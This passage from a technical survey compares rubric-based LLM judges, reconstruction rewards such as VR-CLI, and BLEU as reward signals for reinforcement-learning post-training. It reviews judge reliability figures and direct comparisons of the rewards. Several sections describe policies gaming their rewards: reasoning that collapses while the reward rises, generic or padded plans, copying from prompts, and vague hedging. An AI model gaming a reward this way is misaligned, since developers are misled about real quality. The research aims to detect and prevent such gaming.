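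One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. Three of the seven criteria are that the response recommends a safe dose (weight 5), shows the calculation step by step (weight 3), and explains what a particular blood measurement indicates (weight 2). On these three alone, a response that gives the dose and explains the measurement but skips the calculation earns

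$$\frac{5\times1+3\times0+2\times1}{5+3+2}=0.7$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored one, the formula becomes the verifiable reward used for mathematics problems.

Because the formula is a sum, a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. A response that gives no safe dose but meets the other two criteria earns 0.5, the same as one that gives only the dose. These three criteria also allow only seven different totals. If the policy writes 16 responses, some must tie, and GRPO assigns tied responses the same advantage.

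Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Besides the weighted sum, they tried having the judge give a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. This second version did better overall, and the rubric results below come from it. The scores are for 1,000 conversations held out from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

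| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, which favors policies trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini also graded the finished policies, so some of the gain could reflect that model's grading biases. Neither objection applies to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. On that test, rubric training beat training on a plain rating by up to a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

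### What the design choices cost

Marking each criterion in a separate call improves accuracy but requires many more calls to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so 16 responses to one prompt would need about 120 calls instead of 16. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' marks with reference labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% when it marked the whole list at once.

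In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same choice in reinforcement learning. Marking all the criteria at once produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made a 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

Scoring each rubric criterion separately can miss how the parts of a response work together. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore average the rubric score with an overall rating and, where the prompt sets limits such as length or format, the pass rate of small programs that check them. With equal weights, a response that scores 0.7 on the rubric, 0.6 overall and 1 on the programs would receive 0.77. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scorer ranks better responses above worse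 ones, this method raised one Qwen judge's score from 66.3 to 78.1 and a stronger one's from 80.0 to 85.1. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1, so preference models are still competitive with much larger judges.

The judge can answer true or false for each criterion, or rate it from 0 to 10. Ratings produce fewer ties, which helps because GRPO needs reward differences within a group. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, Zhang and colleagues found that ratings gave the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed less often with labels from three stronger models than true-or-false verdicts did. Many of the differences between policies were small, but the result suggests that judges shouldn't be chosen by accuracy alone, since a slightly less accurate judge can produce a better policy if it gives fewer ties.

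The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning first raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, asking for the verdict first and then the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

A judge that compares responses in pairs doesn't need to keep a consistent scale. But 16 responses form 120 pairs, and the order of the responses can affect the judgment, so a careful developer runs each pair in both orders. A preference reward model avoids these comparisons during training because it has already learned from pairs and scores each response once.

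Fixed rubrics are easy to reuse, and a developer can inspect them before training starts. Weng and colleagues write theirs from the prompt alone, so the same criteria apply to every response to that prompt. They contrast this with OpenRS, which generates new criteria for each pair of responses during training. New criteria can adapt as the policy changes, whereas a fixed list provides no training signal once every rollout satisfies it. But when the criteria change, a reward of 0.7 late in training may not be comparable to 0.7 at the start.

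### Who writes the rubric

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well as human-written ones, while rubrics written without a reference did worse. In a separate test, removing the labels that weighted criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of responses from JudgeBench. GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. When the model writing the rubrics also saw sample responses, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

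Their own method raised it to 73.3%. A model reads eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion can't distinguish among the responses that meet it. The method then discards criteria that overlap with others and criteria that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. This last filter relies on the stronger model's response being better, so it can remove a valid criterion on which the weaker model happened to do better. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

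Length alone doesn't make a rubric more informative. Shen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the chance of preferring the wrong response has an upper bound that shrinks as this ratio grows:

$$\Xi=\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion indicates the better response, and $\Sigma$ records the size of the criteria's errors and how strongly they correlate. If $m$ criteria are equally useful and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the ratio is proportional to $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. Ten criteria therefore give ten times the ratio of a single criterion when their errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.8 times when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more criteria can never raise the ratio above twice that of a single criterion. The method therefore gives less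 weight to criteria that tend to rise and fall together.

### How reliably judges apply a rubric

Judges do best when a criterion has a definite answer in the text. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human labels, each recording whether a research report or the log of a coding task met one criterion. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding logs, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that called for subjective preference, so these results are weak evidence of whether a judge can recognise good prose.

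*RubricEval* reports much worse results. On its hard set, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. Pan and colleagues built this set from criteria on which four models kept disagreeing, so these scores overstate how often judges err on ordinary criteria. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the labels, so o3's score of 84.8%, the highest, is hard to interpret. In a check of 160 items from across the benchmark, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

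The choice of judge can change the reward a great deal. When Pan and colleagues had three models mark the same responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. Having the judges reason and mark one criterion per call narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%. Strong judges also make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. Majority voting over several runs of one judge helped up to three to five votes and very little after that, because voting removes random errors but not the ones a judge makes every time.

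LLM judges agree with people less on subjective criteria than on verifiable ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on questions about culture. On a verifiable criterion, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation among the people. On two subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% of the correlation among the people. The judges agreed with one another more than with the people, so a panel of models can be unanimous and still disagree with human readers.

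Clearer rubrics may not close this gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Results were better in a narrower professional setting. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three models with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 rubric marks for financial reports. The models agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% agreement among the analysts.

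Most of these figures come from a fixed set of responses, whereas a reward has to work on whatever the policy writes. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge's and reviewers' ratings of whether a solution reached the correct result had a correlation of 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by language models. In reinforcement learning, all rollouts are written by a language model, and training also moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

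### A judge against a trained reward model

Wei and colleagues compared the two sources of reward on Chinese greetings, a short form of creative writing. They trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 7,896 pairs, chosen by the sequence of models described above. They also used a language model as a judge, which scored each greeting 0 or 1. To improve the judge's instructions, they had another model write poor greetings that were hard to detect, and a third model analyse the judge's mistakes. They then used each reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, and human experts rated the results.

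| Training method | Rated excellent, common occasions | Rated excellent, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| SFT only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge, no SFT | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| SFT, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| SFT, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is better, and it produced their top result, but that result compares a judge without SFT to a reward model with SFT. When both started from the same fine-tuned model, the reward model was ahead by 1.6 points on common occasions and 1.0 on others. The judge's clearer advantage was that it could train the original model directly, whereas training with the reward model failed to converge without SFT. The judge also needed no preference dataset. All the differences between the two rewards are small, and results on festive greetings may not apply to longer writing such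 as a chapter of a novel.

### Showing the judge an answer

A judge can also use a reference answer, which makes it more like a reconstruction reward. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged information" for anything that helps with grading and is available to the grader but not to the model being evaluated. Examples are worked solutions, prompt-specific guidelines, earlier ratings, search results and image descriptions.

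The largest gains from privileged information came on difficult questions. On Olympiad-level mathematics, the rank correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preferences between pairs of solutions and those of human experts was 0.34 without the reference solution and 0.71 with it. A program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, privileged information more than doubled the correlation with the average human rating, and the reference answer contributed the most. Human graders also improved when they had the same material.

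On RewardBench, an earlier test of choosing the better response, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 88.1% to 94.4% with guidelines and without reference answers. The researchers wrote some guidelines by hand for particular parts of the benchmark and had a model derive others from 20 rated examples in each of the remaining parts. Because the guidelines were fitted to the benchmark, a new task might benefit less. All these graders are from 2024, so stronger judges may gain less from the same help.

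Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench results suggest that the benefit extends to training, since policies did better when the judge was given a reference answer or a rubric based on one. Experts or stronger language models wrote the references, so the results don't show that the improvement comes from human writing in particular.

A rubric based on a reference answer may also take little from it. One science prompt is about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. Only the first of the rubric's seven criteria restates this answer. The model that wrote the rubric drew the other six, including one that requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" work, from the question and its own knowledge.

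A reconstruction reward such as VR-CLI only measures how probable the real chapter is, whereas a judge given the same chapter compares it with the policy's version and weighs the differences. The judge can therefore overlook a weak scene or favour a familiar style. On Vibe-Eval, a preference for longer answers could explain 73.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors without privileged information and 63.6% with it. A preference for its own answers could explain 43.3% of the errors without the information and 45.5% with it.

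## Whether a higher reconstruction score means better work

A reconstruction reward has no judge for the policy to flatter, but it depends on its own assumption. Gurung and Lapata state that VR-CLI assumes the generator's own chapters will get better if training makes it more likely to produce the real ones. This isn't tested during training, because the generator writes no chapters until afterwards. *OPERA* describes perplexity as a more objective reward for open-ended tasks than a judge's score. Perplexity is objective in the sense that the same model and texts always give the same number, but that number could still be a poor measure of quality.

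### What readers preferred

To test the assumption, Gurung and Lapata picked five chapters at random from each of four novels that the policy hadn't trained on. Four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote each chapter. One wrote directly from the story information, one used a plan from the untrained policy, one used a plan from the trained policy, and one was the SFT model. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. The annotators all worked in creative writing and had English as their main language. For each pair of versions, one annotator read the story information and both versions, which took about half an hour, and compared them on plot, characters, creativity, development, language and overall quality.

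The table shows the overall judgements of chapters written from trained plans, including results from a repeat of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. The preference probability excludes ties.

| Model size | Compared with | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained plans | 11 | 3 | 6 | 64.7% |
| 7B | No plan | 13 | 3 | 4 | 76.5% |
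| 7B | SFT | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90.0% |
| 3B | Untrained plans | 10 | 4 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 3B | No plan | 9 | 3 | 8 | 52.9% |
| 3B | SFT | 16 | 3 | 1 | 94.1% |

The comparison with untrained plans matters most, because the two sets of plans differ only in the reward. It is also the least certain of the 7B results. If readers had no real preference, 17 decided judgements would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 6 about a third of the time, and at least as unevenly as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time. The win over SFT is clear, but it is weak evidence about the reward, since the SFT model had overfitted and its chapters were repetitive.

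Chapters written with the trained 7B model's plans had a preference probability of 81% on creativity and 80% on language over chapters written without a plan, but only 53% on plot and 47% on characters. The weak plot and character results are odd for a method that trains a model to plan. The plans may have improved the prose more than the story, though each figure is based on fewer than 20 decided judgements.

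Readers also disagreed often. Gurung and Lapata had three people judge each of 20 pairs of chapters, one written with an untrained plan and the other with no plan. They calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.21 for overall quality and 0.06 for language. They expected this comparison to be the hardest, so agreement on the others may be higher. Random disagreement tends to pull a preference towards 50%, so it is more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one. Length doesn't explain the preferences either, since the 7B model's chapters averaged 1,480 words with trained plans and 1,487 with no plan. The share of distinct words was also about the same.

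A more direct test of the assumption is whether plans with larger likelihood improvements led to chapters that readers preferred. Across 60 judgements of the 7B model's chapters, the rank correlation between improvement and preference was 0.33. A correlation this large would be unlikely if the two were unrelated (p = 0.01), but it is weak. Squaring it suggests that improvement accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ranked preferences.

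The poor 3B results are roughly what we would expect if a higher reconstruction score means better work. After training, the small model's plans improved the likelihood of real science-fiction chapters by only 0.09% on average and made chapters in the other three genres slightly less likely. Training barely raised the score, so there was little reason to expect better chapters. The 7B results by genre fit the assumption less well. Trained plans improved prediction by 1.11% in fantasy, where readers split evenly between chapters with trained plans and chapters with no plan. In historical fiction the improvement was 0.60%, but readers preferred the trained plans three to one. With so few judgements per genre, this mismatch could easily be chance.

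In early trials, annotators preferred the real chapters to the generated ones. This supports using published novels as the withheld texts, since there would be little point in predicting chapters that readers disliked. It also shows that the generated chapters had much room for improvement. A plan can improve the output of a 7-billion-parameter generator only to a limited extent when the generator itself gets no training, and every comparison in the table is between chapters that readers would have rejected in favour of the published one. These comparisons don't show whether a likelihood score can distinguish good chapters from excellent ones, which a developer training a much stronger model would need it to do.

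Later work on the same task gives some further support. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, trained models with a modified version of the VR-CLI reward and repeated the human evaluation with five methods, collecting 20 judgements for each pair. Their method, LiteReason, uses latent reasoning, in which the model replaces some of its written reasoning with vectors that it feeds back to itself without turning them into words. Readers' rankings of the methods largely followed the automatic scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning came first, with a score of 0.666, and LiteReason came second, with 0.478. The untrained model and two other latent-reasoning methods were well behind, with scores between 0.045 and 0.118.

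This is better evidence than a single correlation, because the five methods raise the score in different ways or not at all. But it comes from an overlapping group of researchers using the same books and the same type of generator. The results also suggest that long reasoning isn't essential to the gain. LiteReason averaged 193 tokens per plan, compared with 721 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and achieved 69% of the improvement.

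*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the next chapter, but replaces the reconstruction reward with scores from three judges, each with a different rubric. The model receives no reward unless it both writes a chapter and updates its record of the story. The reward isn't based on the real chapter, so the experiment doesn't test whether a higher reconstruction score means better work.

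### When the reasoning disappears

The main evidence against the assumption comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who used the policy itself as the scorer. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long answers. Training with the log-probability reward lowered the perplexity of unseen answers every time, but SFT, which involves no reasoning, lowered it by the same amount.

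| Model and data | Perplexity before | After log-probability reward | After SFT | Reasoning tokens before | Reasoning tokens after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

The token counts include formatting, and a model that does no reasoning has a count of 5, so the policies had almost stopped reasoning. Their scores rose because they had learned to predict this kind of answer directly, as an SFT model does. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was successful, even though the reward was supposed to improve the reasoning.

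Kwiatkowski and colleagues have only a partial explanation. At the start of training, the models predicted an answer better directly after the question than after a chain of thought. To see whether length mattered, the researchers generated 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems. Across all the chains for the proofs, length was almost unrelated to the answer's log-probability, but for any one proof, longer chains tended to make the answer less likely. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares chains only with others for the same prompt, so it favours shorter ones from the first steps.

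That explains why the chains get shorter at first, but not why they stay short. On mathematics problems with short answers, the chains also shortened at first under the log-probability reward, but then they recovered. One explanation is that useful long chains take longer to learn, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the probability reward causes no such dip on the same problems, and that if it were right, rewarding longer chains should have helped.

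The researchers also suggest that the model may reason internally while it processes a long answer. A language model computes again at every token, so a proof of several hundred tokens gives it many more chances to work something out than a short numerical answer does. Written reasoning would therefore be more useful before a short answer. Training on answers of intermediate length could test this, but the researchers left that for later.

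They tried three remedies. The first two were a KL penalty and a penalty for each token a chain fell below a minimum length, which they varied between 100 and 500 tokens. Both preserved the policy's reasoning but made the correct answers less likely, and stronger penalties reduced the likelihood more. The third was a warm start, in which they first trained the model to predict correct answers placed after its own chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then left chains of about 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity was no better than with SFT.

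A much longer run may give a different result. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO, which scores a group of chains together, eventually reached a higher likelihood than SFT on long proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried JEPO, but the chains shrank to 34 tokens for Llama, with no clear gain over SFT. They note that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. A policy may therefore recover from the collapse with enough computation, but this takes far more computation than training on short answers.

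All these results on proofs measure likelihood, so they don't show whether anyone would find the finished proofs better. On short mathematics problems, where accuracy is easy to check, likelihood and accuracy can diverge sharply. Llama's SFT version had a perplexity of 2.63 on the correct answers to MATH problems and solved 14% of the problems. After reinforcement learning with exact matching, its perplexity was much worse, at 13.87, but it solved 43%. These figures compare different models, each predicting the answers for itself. Likelihood and accuracy may be more closely linked in a reward, which compares several outputs under one scorer.

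In Tang and colleagues' training runs on MATH, the share of answers that a checking program marked correct generally rose as JEPO raised the likelihood of the correct answers. In one run, though, that share fell slightly late in training. The researchers attribute the drop to the fact that JEPO raises the likelihood of one exact string, while the checker also accepts equivalent forms.

### Why VR-CLI may have kept its reasoning

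The same collapse didn't happen with VR-CLI. The 7B model's reasoning averaged 777 words before training and 796 after. The 3B model's fell from 846 to 722, a much smaller drop than in the proof experiments. No experiment has isolated the cause, so the following explanations are inferences from the design.

The clearest difference is that VR-CLI freezes the generator, so it lacks the SFT term that let the policy in the proof experiments improve its score while ignoring its own reasoning. Tang and colleagues mention the missing term as a shortcoming because the update optimizes only part of the likelihood objective. But leaving it out may help preserve the reasoning, since only a better plan can raise the score.

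However, freezing the scorer probably isn't enough by itself. If shorter chains make the answer more likely from the start, a policy could still learn to write less. VR-CLI's thresholds remove much of that incentive. Untrained plans slightly lowered the log-likelihood on average, so with raw log-likelihood as the reward, an empty plan would have scored higher than the average untrained plan. With the thresholds, an empty plan and a harmful plan both earn zero.

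The generator also receives only the finished plan, so the policy can reason at length beforehand without putting more text between the story information and the chapter. In the proof experiments, the answer came after the entire chain of thought. Group size and prompt length may also matter. Gurung and Lapata sampled 16 plans for each prompt, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled four chains for each long answer, and a larger group is more likely to contain a useful one. The prompts for the novels averaged about 6,400 tokens in the training set, so the policy had plenty of material to select and organise in a plan. Training on the proofs with a frozen scorer and the same thresholds would help separate these explanations.

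### Generic advice and copied prompts

Reasoning can also become empty while staying long. Gurung and colleagues found that a policy trained with the original VR-CLI reward repeated itself and drifted towards generic writing advice. In one example, the policy planned a later chapter of *The God of the Woods*, in which an officer questions a character called Louise about a girl's disappearance. After mentioning the questioning, the policy wrote that the chapter is important, that the story is near its conclusion, and that "the chapter ends with the reader eager to know what will happen next".

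Gurung and Lapata's own examples show the same problem. In chapter 10 of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, the girls cast a spell that transfers one girl's vomiting to a doctor. The untrained 7B model wrote a long run of meaningless citation tags, then a usable scene-by-scene plan for the chapter. This improved the likelihood of the real chapter by 1.50%, for a reward of 0.9. The trained model's plan restated the spell and its effects, then described the end of the chapter over and over. It also had a character reunite with her daughter years later, which seems to belong to the end of the book. This plan improved the likelihood by 2.58%, enough for the full reward of 1. It is clearly the worse plan, though it may still have led to a good chapter.

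Nobody has traced how sentences like these make a real chapter more likely, but style priming is a plausible explanation. Text about chapters, feelings and endings may push the generator towards the vocabulary and rhythm of published fiction, which would raise the probability of ordinary words in almost any novel. Ranard's test with equations also points to style, because the small model's advantage disappeared once he adapted the scorer to the style of the papers.

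If a plan contains only general advice, it should help to predict chapters from other books too. Gurung and colleagues turned this into a change to the reward:

$$R=I(x,y,a)-\gamma\,I(x,y^{r},a)$$

Here $I$ is VR-CLI's percentage improvement, $x$ the story information, $a$ the plan, $y$ the real next chapter, $y^r$ a random chapter from a different book, and $\gamma$ a weight, set to 0.5. All the plans in a group are scored with the same random chapter, so no plan scores lower because it was given a different one.

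Suppose a generic plan improves the likelihood of both the real chapter and a random one by 2%, while a specific plan improves the real chapter by 1.4% and the random one by 0.2%. The original measure gives the generic plan the higher score. The new reward subtracts half the improvement on the random chapter, so the generic plan scores 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the specific plan scores 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. However, a specific plan that improved the real chapter by 0.9% and the random one not at all would score 0.9, still below the generic plan, which keeps half its original score.

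The change affected the plans much more than the reasoning before them. The ratio of distinct words to total words nearly tripled in the plans, from 0.046 to 0.136, but rose only from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning. In the plan for Louise's chapter produced with the new reward, the officer looks down on her, and she responds with sarcasm and worry about her brother. There is good evidence that the plans became more specific, but little that the chapters improved, because Gurung and colleagues did not ask readers to compare chapters from the two rewards.

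A random chapter from another book also can't show whether a plan merely imitates the style of this particular novel. Another chapter from the same book could, but Gurung and colleagues point out that this might discourage the policy from mentioning true facts about characters who appear in both chapters. Style priming may also improve the chapter by leading a weak generator to write more like a novelist, which would fit the high ratings for language and creativity. The problem is that the plan is rewarded for ideas about the story that it doesn't contain. A developer could get the same benefit from a fixed instruction in the prompt.

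Trained policies also copied more from their prompts. The share of three-word sequences in the 7B model's reasoning that did not appear in the story information fell from 61% before training to 30% after. The prompt includes the plot sketch and a study-guide website's synopsis of the withheld chapter, so the policy is filling in known events rather than deciding what should happen. An author who used the system on an unfinished book would have to supply the synopsis.

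The generator already has the synopsis, so a plan gets no credit merely for passing it on. But a small model may use a long prompt poorly, so repeating the right facts just before the chapter could still make the chapter easier to predict. The copying appeared much more in the reasoning than in the finished chapters. About 77% of the three-word sequences in the chapters were new, whether the plans came from a trained or an untrained model.

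Subtracting the score obtained without a plan doesn't show that the plan's reasoning caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues make this point about RLPR, which subtracts a similar baseline. The baseline prompt can also differ in wording from the prompt with the plan, and that difference alone could change the perplexity. A stronger test would replace the plan with a copy of the synopsis, or with an equally long extract from the story information, as Ranard did with his equations. If the copied text scored as well as the plan, the policy should get no credit for planning.

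*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a different defence. In that paper, a model learns to rewrite questions so that another model can answer them more easily. The rewriter could cheat by adding hints about the answer, so a judge model measures the perplexity of the correct answer before and after the rewriting. The rewriter receives a penalty if the perplexity falls by more than a set proportion. This works because the main reward depends on whether the other model answers correctly. A reconstruction reward, however, trains the policy to lower perplexity, so penalising large falls would also penalise the best plans.

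### Memorised books, padding and roads not taken

Other ways to raise the score are plausible, most obviously memorisation, but the experiments on novels don't document them. If *The God of the Woods* had been in the generator's original training data, a plan might need only to name the book or quote a distinctive phrase to make the real chapter much more likely. Unusually low perplexity without a plan, or much larger gains on famous old books than on new ones, would suggest memorisation.

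Gurung and Lapata guard against this by using recent books and leaving out sequels and retellings. This safeguard is imperfect because the Qwen models came out in 2024, the same year as the books, but the researchers found little evidence that the models had been trained on the texts. Splitting the data by book separately protects against a policy that learns the plots or styles of its training novels, and the likelihood gains carried over to the four test novels. A long-running project would need a steady supply of new books, since each new generator will probably have been trained on the old ones.

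Padding could raise some scores without making the withheld text any more likely. *NOVER* (2025) corrects for the length of the reasoning by dividing the average negative log-likelihood of the reference answer by

$$N=\max(1,\,1+\log|t|)$$

where $|t|$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The result, turned back into a perplexity, determines the reward. The correction offsets the tendency of long reasoning to score badly. But suppose the ordinary perplexity of the answer is 12 after 100 tokens of reasoning and still 12 after 400. The corrected value falls from 1.56 to 1.43, and a lower value counts as better. A policy could exploit this by adding words that do nothing. NOVER's extra reward for short reasoning that also improves the score may limit the problem, and logging the uncorrected perplexity alongside the corrected one would show whether it was happening.

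The hardest problem is that a withheld text is only one of many good answers. A plan in which Peter and Carl meet in person might lead to an excellent chapter, but it would probably make Moore's telephone call less likely and so receive no reward. Ranard's limit on the penalty for any single token helps with differences in wording or notation, but it helps less with a different scene, which changes hundreds of tokens.

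With many books, the policy can't know which choice each author made, and this creates an incentive to be vague. Imagine that, given the story so far, the chance is 60% that the author used a telephone and 40% that the two men met. A plan that commits to the telephone might lead the generator to give the two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. A plan that leaves the matter open might produce 0.6 and 0.4. Their expected log-likelihoods are

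$$0.6\log 0.95+0.4\log 0.05\approx-1.23\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\log 0.6+0.4\log 0.4\approx-0.67$$

The vague plan earns more on average, although a writer has to choose one scene or the other. This may partly explain why VR-CLI's plans drifted towards general advice, but nobody has tested it. VR-CLI's thresholds somewhat reduce the incentive to be vague, because a wrong guess can't earn less than zero and a right one may earn the full reward.

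Researchers could detect this problem by asking writers for several good plans for the same chapter and checking how many earn a reward. The synopsis in the prompt narrows the choices by fixing the main events, so removing it to stop the leak would make this problem worse. Scoring each plan against several acceptable chapters would address the problem more directly, but a published novel has only one version of each chapter.

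## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of reward

Gurung and Lapata's readers did not compare VR-CLI with a model trained with a judge-based reward. A direct comparison has to use the same starting model and prompts and change only the reward, and several experiments do roughly this. In these experiments, the withheld texts are reference answers to the prompts, many of them written by another language model. Language models also did most of the scoring.

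### Word overlap against a reward model

The simplest way to reward a match with a reference answer is to count shared wording. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, takes every run of one, two, three and four words in an output and finds the share of each that also occurs in the reference. It then combines the four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$, and applies a penalty if the output is too short:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

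Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "The last confirmed sighting of the fish was in 2003" and the policy writes "The last sighting of the fish was in 2003". All nine of the output's words occur in the reference, as do seven of its eight sequences of two consecutive words, five of its seven sequences of three, and four of its six sequences of four. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.80, the penalty for being one word short is 0.89, and the score is 0.72. An output that copies the reference but changes the year to 1932 scores higher, at 0.88, even though its date is wrong.

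Despite this weakness, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU agrees with people fairly often. They took 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared and had several language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user preferred in 74.2% of pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with the user in 76.7% of pairs, and always picking the longer answer did so in 65.1%. BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, while one from a tiny Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer.

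Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts with reference answers, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's output had the lowest BLEU score. They trained each of three models on these prompts twice with GRPO, once with BLEU as the reward and once with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of general requests.

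| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass over the prompts | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU trailed the reward model by 1.3 points on the larger Qwen model and 2.4 on the smaller one, and led by 0.6 on Llama. A random reward left the larger Qwen model at 35.3, so the gains didn't come from GRPO alone. But with the same number of updates, SFT on the references (third row) equalled the reward model on one Qwen model and beat both rewards on the other. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between SFT and GRPO is entirely fair, because the two methods use data so differently.

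They also ran a blind human evaluation, in which two co-authors who had not seen any outputs before compared 120 pairs of answers from the two trained versions of the larger Qwen model. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good, but these percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5% of pairs, so if more than about 5% of pairs were ties, that annotator preferred that model more often than the BLEU-trained one. The annotators also reached only fair agreement on the pairs where both had a preference.

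The BLEU-trained model did slightly better on a check of factual claims. Chang and colleagues used a tool that extracts claims from an answer and looks them up on the web, then combined the share and number of supported claims into a score. On history questions, the BLEU-trained model scored 54.2 and the other model 50.5. On a second set of long answers, the scores were 89.0 and 87.0, and on questions about current facts they were nearly equal. Since BLEU can't recognise a wrong year as an error, the references probably helped indirectly, by training the policy to write the kind of specific statements found in well-informed answers.

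### Keywords and style checks

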